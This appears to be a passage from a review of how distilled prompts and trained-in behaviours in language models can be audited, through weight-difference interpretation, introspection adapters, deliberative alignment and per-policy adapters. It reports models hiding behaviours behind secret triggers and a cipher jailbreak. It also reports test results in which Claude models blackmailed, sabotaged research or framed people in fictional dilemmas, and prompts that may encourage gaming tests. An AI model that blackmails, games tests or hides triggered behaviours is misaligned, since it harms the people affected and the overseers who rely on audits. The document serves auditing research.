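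The shop's distillation would probably leave a readable trace if the shop trained only on refund questions in French. Mixing the same examples into a large general training run might leave no readable trace, even if the developer wasn't trying to hide anything.

#### Training a model to describe the change

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, went a step further and had the model put the change into words. Their method, which they call diff interpretation tuning, uses prompt distillation to make its own training material:

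1. Give a model a system prompt about a favourite topic, such as basketball, and collect its answers.
2. Train a small adapter on those answers without the system prompt, so that the model brings up the topic only after a secret code.
3. Repeat this for thousands of topics, which gives thousands of weight changes with known descriptions.
4. Train one more adapter that makes each altered model name its own topic when asked what it was trained on.

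They then added this last adapter to 100 altered models that it hadn't been trained on. With the adapter, a 4-billion-weight Qwen model's answers averaged 4.76 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.21 without it, and the secret code wasn't needed to get them. But the answers never revealed the code in 100 attempts on each of five models. Goel and colleagues suggest that finding what a model can do may be inherently easier than finding what triggers it. An adapter trained on topics was almost useless for describing models trained on news stories, and vice versa.

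Wider training helps with that. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained one adapter on about 600 altered models with six very different kinds of behaviour, then added a second round of training that favoured accurate descriptions over invented ones. An investigator using the adapter succeeded on 59% of AuditBench attempts. Their paper, *Introspection Adapters*, reports 53% for the next-best tool, but Sheshadri and colleagues now put their best tool at 58%, so the adapter's lead may be very small. The adapter also detected seven of nine models that had secretly learned to answer encoded harmful requests.

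The adapter's main weakness is that it tends to describe behaviours it was trained on even when the model has none of them. It also works much less well on behaviours that were already in the starting model. In one test, two hidden behaviours appeared in 22% and 26% of the model's answers when they were added after the adapter's training, but in only 8% and 10% when they were in the starting model. So if an auditor's "before" copy already contains a distilled prompt from an earlier round, the adapter will probably miss it. Other researchers are also working on describing specific facts and behaviours from weight changes, including in *Imprint Reader* (2026).

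### From one planted behaviour to many distilled rules

Nearly all of these success rates come from models that researchers had deliberately trained to show one behaviour. A production model may contain the effects of dozens of prompts, along with everything else its developer has trained into it, and there are several reasons to expect lower success rates on such a model.

When a model has learned many behaviours, an audit may reveal only some of them. Shenoy and colleagues tried their adapter on a model that had learned dozens of related habits, all meant to score well with an automatic grader. With the adapter, the model revealed 16 of 52 habits in its answers to 100 questions, compared with 2 without it, but it never stated their common purpose. An auditor who did equally well on a shop prompt of 40 rules would find about 12 and, without knowing the total, couldn't tell that 28 were missing.

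Distilled rules are also less conspicuous than most planted behaviours. An investigator who finds that a model always defends the dignity of household objects would realise somebody had trained it to do so, but a 30-day refund limit looks like something any shop assistant might mention. Auditing tools can also be biased towards conspicuous behaviours. When Shenoy and colleagues included harmless behaviours in an adapter's training, its models described the AuditBench behaviours correctly in about 26% of answers, compared with about 41% without them. An adapter tuned to find misconduct may therefore be poor at finding ordinary business rules, while one trained to find both may miss more of the misconduct.

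The mixture of training data matters too. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that narrow training may make their models easier to audit than models whose behaviours developed more diffusely. Minder and colleagues found that a narrow change remained readable when they compared the finished model with a version from before its chatbot training. But the narrow training came last in those experiments, and nobody has shown that the trace survives ten later rounds of training on other things.

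A developer could get a more relevant estimate by running the test on its own model. It could distil a few harmless, made-up rules into a copy, mixed with its usual training data, and count how many an auditor finds without being told what they are. The fraction found, such as three out of ten, would indicate roughly how much confidence to place in an audit that finds nothing in the real model.

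## Can a behaviour be trained in while its specification stays readable?

Auditing a trained behaviour is easier if the developer keeps a readable text that describes it. At a minimum, the developer can save the source prompt, but it may not match what the model learned. Several designs are meant to make the text match the behaviour more closely. The table compares them on whether the text is kept, how well a reader could predict the model's behaviour from it, and how a developer would reverse a change.

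| Design | Readable text | Does it predict behaviour? | Reversing a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train the model to cite rules in its reasoning | The rules, and the reasoning for each answer | Partly, because a model can reason about rules and still break them | Train again |
| Distil one optimised prompt per update | A prompt for every update | Probably the intended effect, but not the side effects | Go back to an earlier checkpoint |
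| Train on a published specification | The specification | The direction of the change, but not its size | Train again |
| Keep each policy in an adapter | A text for each policy | Less well when several policies interact | Switch the policy off |
| Write the lessons into the prompt | The prompt in use | Best of the five, though the weights still matter | Edit the text |

### Rules that the model cites in its reasoning

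Reasoning models write a chain of thought, a kind of working, before they answer. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) explains how the company trained its o-series models to recall safety rules in that working:

1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. Put the rules for one type of risky request in the system prompt, and have the model reason about them and answer.
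3. Have another model, which can also read the rules, score the results, and discard the poor ones.
4. Remove the rules from the system prompt and fine-tune the model on the requests, reasoning and answers.
5. Continue with reinforcement learning, using the same scoring model to help set the reward.

Steps 2 to 4 are context distillation with a filter, except that the reasoning refers to the rules, so the student learns their content as well as the behaviour they produce. If our online shop used this method, its assistant might reason that refunds end after 30 days and that the boots are six weeks old, then refuse the refund. An auditor who read this reasoning would learn about the limit even if they hadn't suspected there was one.

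In OpenAI's example, a user asks in a simple cipher how to pay for an adult website without the police being able to trace the payment. The o1 model decodes the request, recalls a rule against helping people break the law, and refuses. o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o and two competitors' models, without refusing more harmless requests.

The rules that o1 recalled came from OpenAI's internal policies. *STAR-1* (2025) notes that earlier studies of the method hadn't provided concrete policies, and supplies its own for eight categories of risk. Unless the developer publishes the rules, outsiders can read only the parts that appear in the model's reasoning, and only if they can see that reasoning.

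More detailed rules don't necessarily make a model safer. In *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026), Jin, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned two models on 500 examples of reasoning from detailed rules, and then on reasoning from short principles illustrated with cases. The table shows how often an automatic attack succeeded by repeatedly rewording a harmful request.

| Training | Llama-3-8B, % | Deepthought-8B, % |
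|---|---|---|
| None | 44.4 | 84.0 |
| Plain refusals | 37.1 | 51.4 |
| Reasoning from detailed rules | 38.0 | 79.9 |
| Reasoning from principles and cases | 30.5 | 78.6 |

Cases worked better than detailed rules, though only slightly for Deepthought. Plain refusals protected Deepthought best, but they also made the models much less helpful with harmless requests. Jin and colleagues give the example of a teacher whose students have to attack a practice website. A rule against writing cyberattacks would lead the model to refuse, while a case could show that it matters who owns the target. Cases are as readable as rules, but the reader has to infer the principle, and can't tell from a case about boots bought 29 days ago what happens on day 31.

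*Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (2026) trains a model to check answers instead of writing them. The model answers requests, sometimes unsafely, and an expert model judges each answer against the specification and explains its verdict. The first model then learns to produce such verdicts on its own answers. An auditor could compare its verdicts with the specification, but a model that judges answers correctly may still give unsafe ones.

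Learning to reason about rules also doesn't erase older behaviour. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) used seven reasoning models to teach six others. The students learned to reason like their teachers but still gave some unsafe answers, often after apparently competent reasoning. On these answers, the student's probabilities tended to be closer to those of the model before training, which suggests the old behaviour survived.

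The researchers then generated eight answers to each request and kept the one whose activations least resembled the original model's. This reduced successful attacks by 28% to 35% on three tests, but lowered scores by about 8% in school mathematics and 11% in general knowledge. The method also requires the original weights, which is another reason for a developer to keep them.

### Does the stated reason cause the answer?

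A cited rule helps an auditor only if it influences the answer. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) tested whether the reasoning has any influence. They gave four open models 1,946 harmful or borderline requests. For each request, a model wrote five chains of thought and then five answers from each chain. They scored each answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance).

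Answers from the same chain of reasoning varied much less than answers from different chains, so the reasoning did influence the answers. For GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI trained with deliberative alignment, answers from the same chain had an average standard deviation of only 0.003, so the reasoning almost completely determined whether the model refused.

But the influence can come from the wording rather than the argument. Two openings that mention no rule had opposite effects on another model, which had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. It almost always complied when its reasoning began with the model "trying to figure out" how someone might commit identity theft, but refused all 15 times when the reasoning began with "someone is asking me" how to do it.

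Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, are more sceptical about the role of reasoning. They also tested GPT-OSS-20B, along with three other open models. A simple classifier used the activations at the first token of reasoning to predict whether the model would eventually refuse. It was 76% to 88% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing.

They also cut the reasoning short at various points and sampled eight final answers from each fragment. If a share q of those answers are refusals, their measure of variation is

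4q(1 − q),

which is 1 for an even split, 0.44 for seven against one, and 0 if all eight agree. With only the first 20% of the reasoning, the average was already below 0.2. The models often seemed to change their minds in the text, but about 74% of these apparent changes came when the outcome was already almost certain.

These findings are compatible. A clearly harmful request leads to a refusal whatever the chain of thought, so a classifier can predict the result early. The reasoning matters more for borderline requests, where different chains lead to different answers. Yamaguchi and colleagues examined 32 such requests and found that GPT-OSS-20B's decision formed gradually. Also, even when a classifier predicts a decision correctly, the model may not have made it yet.

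Neither team tested whether the particular rule a model cites affects its answer. An auditor who can edit the model's reasoning could check this. If the shop's assistant cites a 30-day limit and refuses a refund for the six-week-old boots, the auditor can change "30" to "60" and let the model continue. If it still refuses, the stated limit probably didn't decide the answer. This is similar to editing a visible prompt, but it affects only one answer. To change the limit for every customer, the shop would have to retrain the model.

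### A readable text for every update

Advice string distillation, proposed in 2026, is meant to replace a kind of training that leaves no readable text. Developers often use reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check. The program rewards any answer that passes, including one that passes by cheating, and nothing in the process describes what the model has learned. The proposal searches for a good prompt first and changes the weights afterwards:

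1. Choose a task and a way to score the answers.
2. Search for the prompt, called an advice string, that gives the highest average score. A language model can suggest variations while a program keeps the best ones.
3. Have a person read the string, then edit or reject it if necessary.
4. Distil the string into the model with on-policy self-distillation.
5. Repeat for other tasks, building on the new weights.

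The proposal's main claim is that anyone who reads the string will have a good idea of how the update will change the model.

A competition set up by the mathematician Terence Tao shows what such a string might look like. Entrants write a cheatsheet that helps a language model decide whether one algebraic equation implies another. One leading entry contains 46 rules for the model to apply in order. Some are labelled as heuristics, so a reader can see where the model relies on a rule of thumb rather than a proof.

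Nobody has reported testing the whole proposal, but Ye and colleagues came close when they scored 300 collections of lessons written by a model and distilled the best one. Experiments on subliminal learning also support the claim in one respect, by showing that the source prompt can be a much better guide to the trained behaviour than the training data. A person can't find a love of owls in the lists of numbers used for training, but can read it in the prompt used to generate them.

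However, a prompt describes only the intended change. Nobody could have predicted from Wang and colleagues' medical prompt that a student would get worse at classifying harmful text, or from Davion and Rui's long worked solutions that students would stop showing their working. A prompt also doesn't show how many rounds of distillation the developer ran, and more rounds can strengthen the behaviour. Reading the prompt should therefore reveal the purpose of an update, but the updated model still needs testing.

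The search can also pick a string that scores well for reasons a reader doesn't notice. Suppose the best string for a programming task is "make sure every test passes before you finish". A reviewer would probably approve it, but it might raise the score partly by encouraging the model to game the tests. A similar focus on passing tests seemed to have that effect in Azarbal and colleagues' experiment. The search could also produce gibberish unless the developer limits it to readable text.

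The developer can test each string as an ordinary prompt before distilling it, a preview that reinforcement learning doesn't provide. Reversing an update later is harder. If the developer has distilled 100 strings in sequence and wants to remove the fortieth, the cleanest way is to return to the checkpoint before it and repeat the next 60 updates. Those updates may have different effects the second time, because each starts from different weights.

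### Training on a published specification

Anthropic trains Claude partly on its constitution, which has been public since January 2026. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied how different kinds of training affect Claude's behaviour in fictional ethical dilemmas. In each one, the model acts on its own and can pursue its goals by doing something harmful, such as blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime.

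The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well. This reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. They then used a form of context distillation, with an added instruction as the source prompt. The best instruction reduced misbehaviour to about 3%.

The team published that instruction, which describes an assistant that opposes deception, works openly and leaves final decisions to humans. The assistant behaved well in both sets of training answers, but it reasoned more about its ethical obligations in the set generated with the instruction. The researchers conclude that a model learns more from good reasons than from good actions alone.

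Training on dilemmas so similar to the test can suppress misbehaviour in the test without making the model much better elsewhere, so the test becomes a poorer warning sign. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such dilemmas, had a blackmail rate near zero. But in situations unlike its training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

The researchers got better results from conversations in which a user faces the dilemma and Claude gives advice. They instructed Claude to follow the constitution when writing each answer, then had it revise the answer with the relevant section in its input. Training on 3 million tokens of this advice reduced misbehaviour to about 1%, a rate that had taken about 85 million tokens of the dilemmas to reach. Without the revision, the rate was 19%. An auditor would therefore need to know about the revision as well as the constitution.

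In another experiment, training a model on generated documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a smaller Claude model, the benefits of training on such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Models that remembered the constitution better also tended to behave better, so they weren't merely memorising the text. But they gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, which suggests they didn't fully apply the description to themselves.

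A reader of the constitution could have predicted that blackmail would become less common, but not that it would still occur 19% of the time. Kutasov and colleagues report that Opus 4.5 later scored 0% on these tests, but warn that it could still misbehave in situations the tests don't cover. Even Opus 4.5 gave different answers when asked about Claude's beliefs and when asked about its own. Publishing a specification is therefore weak evidence that the model follows it.

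The team also tried a form of recontextualisation. One of the published instructions tells the model to stop at nothing to achieve its goals, and placing it before well-behaved answers during training reduced misbehaviour further. An auditor who saw only this instruction could easily misread it too.

### A separate adapter for each policy

An adapter makes a change much easier to reverse, because the original weights stay the same. The shop could distil its language rule into one adapter and its refund rule into another, and store the text of each rule beside its adapter. To cut the limit from 30 days to 14, it would replace only the refund adapter.

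When several adapters are active, their corrections to the weights add up, but their effects on the model's output don't, because models pass many of their internal values through nonlinear functions. One simple function turns every negative number into zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. Suppose a value is −1 and each of two adapters raises it by 0.8. Either adapter alone brings the value to −0.2, so the output is still 0 and the adapter seems to have no effect. Together they bring the value to 0.6, and the output is also 0.6. An auditor who tested the adapters one at a time would miss this. Ten adapters can form 45 pairs and 1,024 combinations in total, counting the one with every adapter off.

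Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Compliance2LoRA*, avoid training a model for every combination. Their hypernetwork takes the policy texts as input and generates a single adapter for whichever policies the developer has switched on. To train it, they collected a model's answers with all the policies in its prompt, with all but the relevant one, with only the relevant one, and with none. Their results with every policy on were as follows:

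| Method | Safe answers, 1.5B model, % | Safe answers, 7B model, % |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70.8 | 80.0 |
| Policies in the prompt | 87.5 | 93.6 |
| Deliberative alignment | 84.5 | 97.0 |
| Generated adapter | 90.1 | 97.6 |

The generated adapter did slightly better than deliberative alignment on both models. On the larger model, it used an average of 577 tokens per request, compared with 2,082 with the policies in the prompt. This result is more promising than Charakorn and colleagues' attempt to use a hypernetwork trained on documents to turn "You are a useful assistant." into an adapter.

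Switching policies off worked less cleanly. Switching off the policies on misinformation and privacy reduced the larger model's reasoning about them by 77% and 52%, and hardly changed its reasoning about sexual content. But switching off the policies on privacy and sexual content changed how often it reasoned about misinformation by 34%, although that policy was still on. The adapter isn't necessarily the cause, because deleting the same two policies from a prompt changed it by 36%. An auditor can't assume that removing a policy from either an adapter or a prompt leaves the others unaffected.

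An adapter can also make a model less accurate on questions unrelated to what the adapter was trained on. In *Context Distillation as Latent Memory Management*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) distilled each of many documents into its own adapter. When the system always used an adapter, a 7-billion-weight model's accuracy on common-sense questions fell from 85.2% to 72.4%. To reduce this loss, they generate one token with the adapter on, then switch the adapter off if the model is very uncertain about that token. On a model with half a billion weights, this raised accuracy from 37.3% to 45.6%, close to the 47.8% it scored without an adapter.

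Training one adapter on every document in turn worked far worse than using separate adapters, because new documents overwrote old ones. But the separate adapters still lost much of the content. On a reading test, the 7-billion-weight model scored 85.4 with the right document in its prompt, 57.0 with the right adapter, and about 47 when the system chose the adapter itself. If the shop used such a system, its auditor would need a log of which adapter was active for each answer.

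Developers may be able to build separable parts into a model from the start. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a July 2026 method that confines potentially dangerous knowledge during pretraining to modules that developers can switch off.

### Leaving the lessons in the prompt

The most readable option is to leave the weights unchanged and put whatever the model needs to learn into its prompt. In *Prompt-Level Distillation* (Badhe and Shah, 2026), a large model writes a general rule for each training example, given the correct answer. A program groups similar rules, and a large model merges each group into one instruction. A smaller model then answers the training examples with these instructions in its prompt, and the large model revises the instructions wherever they lead to mistakes.

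The method was tested on three tasks. In StereoSet, the task is to identify whether a sentence concerns gender, race, profession or religion. In Contract-NLI, it is to decide whether a contract supports a claim, contradicts it or doesn't mention it. LogiQA consists of questions from logic exams. The best possible score on each is 1.

| Task | Model | No rules | Fine-tuned | Rules in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
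| StereoSet | Gemma-3 4B | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| StereoSet | Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Contract-NLI | Gemma-3 4B | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Contract-NLI | Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| LogiQA | Gemma-3 4B | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| LogiQA | Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.56 |

The rules beat fine-tuning every time, though often by only a point. The fine-tuned models were trained on the large model's reasoning rather than the finished rules. Badhe and Shah didn't distil the final prompt into the weights, so their results don't show whether context distillation would have worked better than keeping the prompt.

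The finished rules are easy to check. The four rules for StereoSet classify any nationality as race and any caste as religion, and a reviewer who disagreed could change either rule in seconds. A person could also spot conflicts among the early rules for contracts. Under one rule, a contract that requires the return of all information, without exceptions, contradicts the claim that a party may keep some. Under another, such a contract doesn't address the claim.

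The main drawback is the prompt's length. The contract prompt has 4,630 tokens, so a million requests would add 4.63 billion input tokens. Claude Fable 5.2 charges $0.20 per million cached tokens, so this would cost $926, plus the cost of storing the prompt. A longer prompt isn't necessarily better. With Gemini 2 Flash, a version with 6,449 tokens scored 0.79, compared with 0.83 for the shorter one. The method also suits classification better than tasks such as complex arithmetic, where a model has to work through each problem rather than just apply a rule.

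*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) uses a similar approach for agents. After each action, the system is told only whether the action was dangerous, and from these signals it develops written rules such as "Avoid pushing boxes toward walls". The model's weights never change and the model remembers nothing between calls, so everything learned from the signals must be in the written rules. An auditor can read them all, delete one and run the agent again. But the agent may also avoid pushing boxes toward walls because of its original training, in which case deleting that rule would not change its behaviour.
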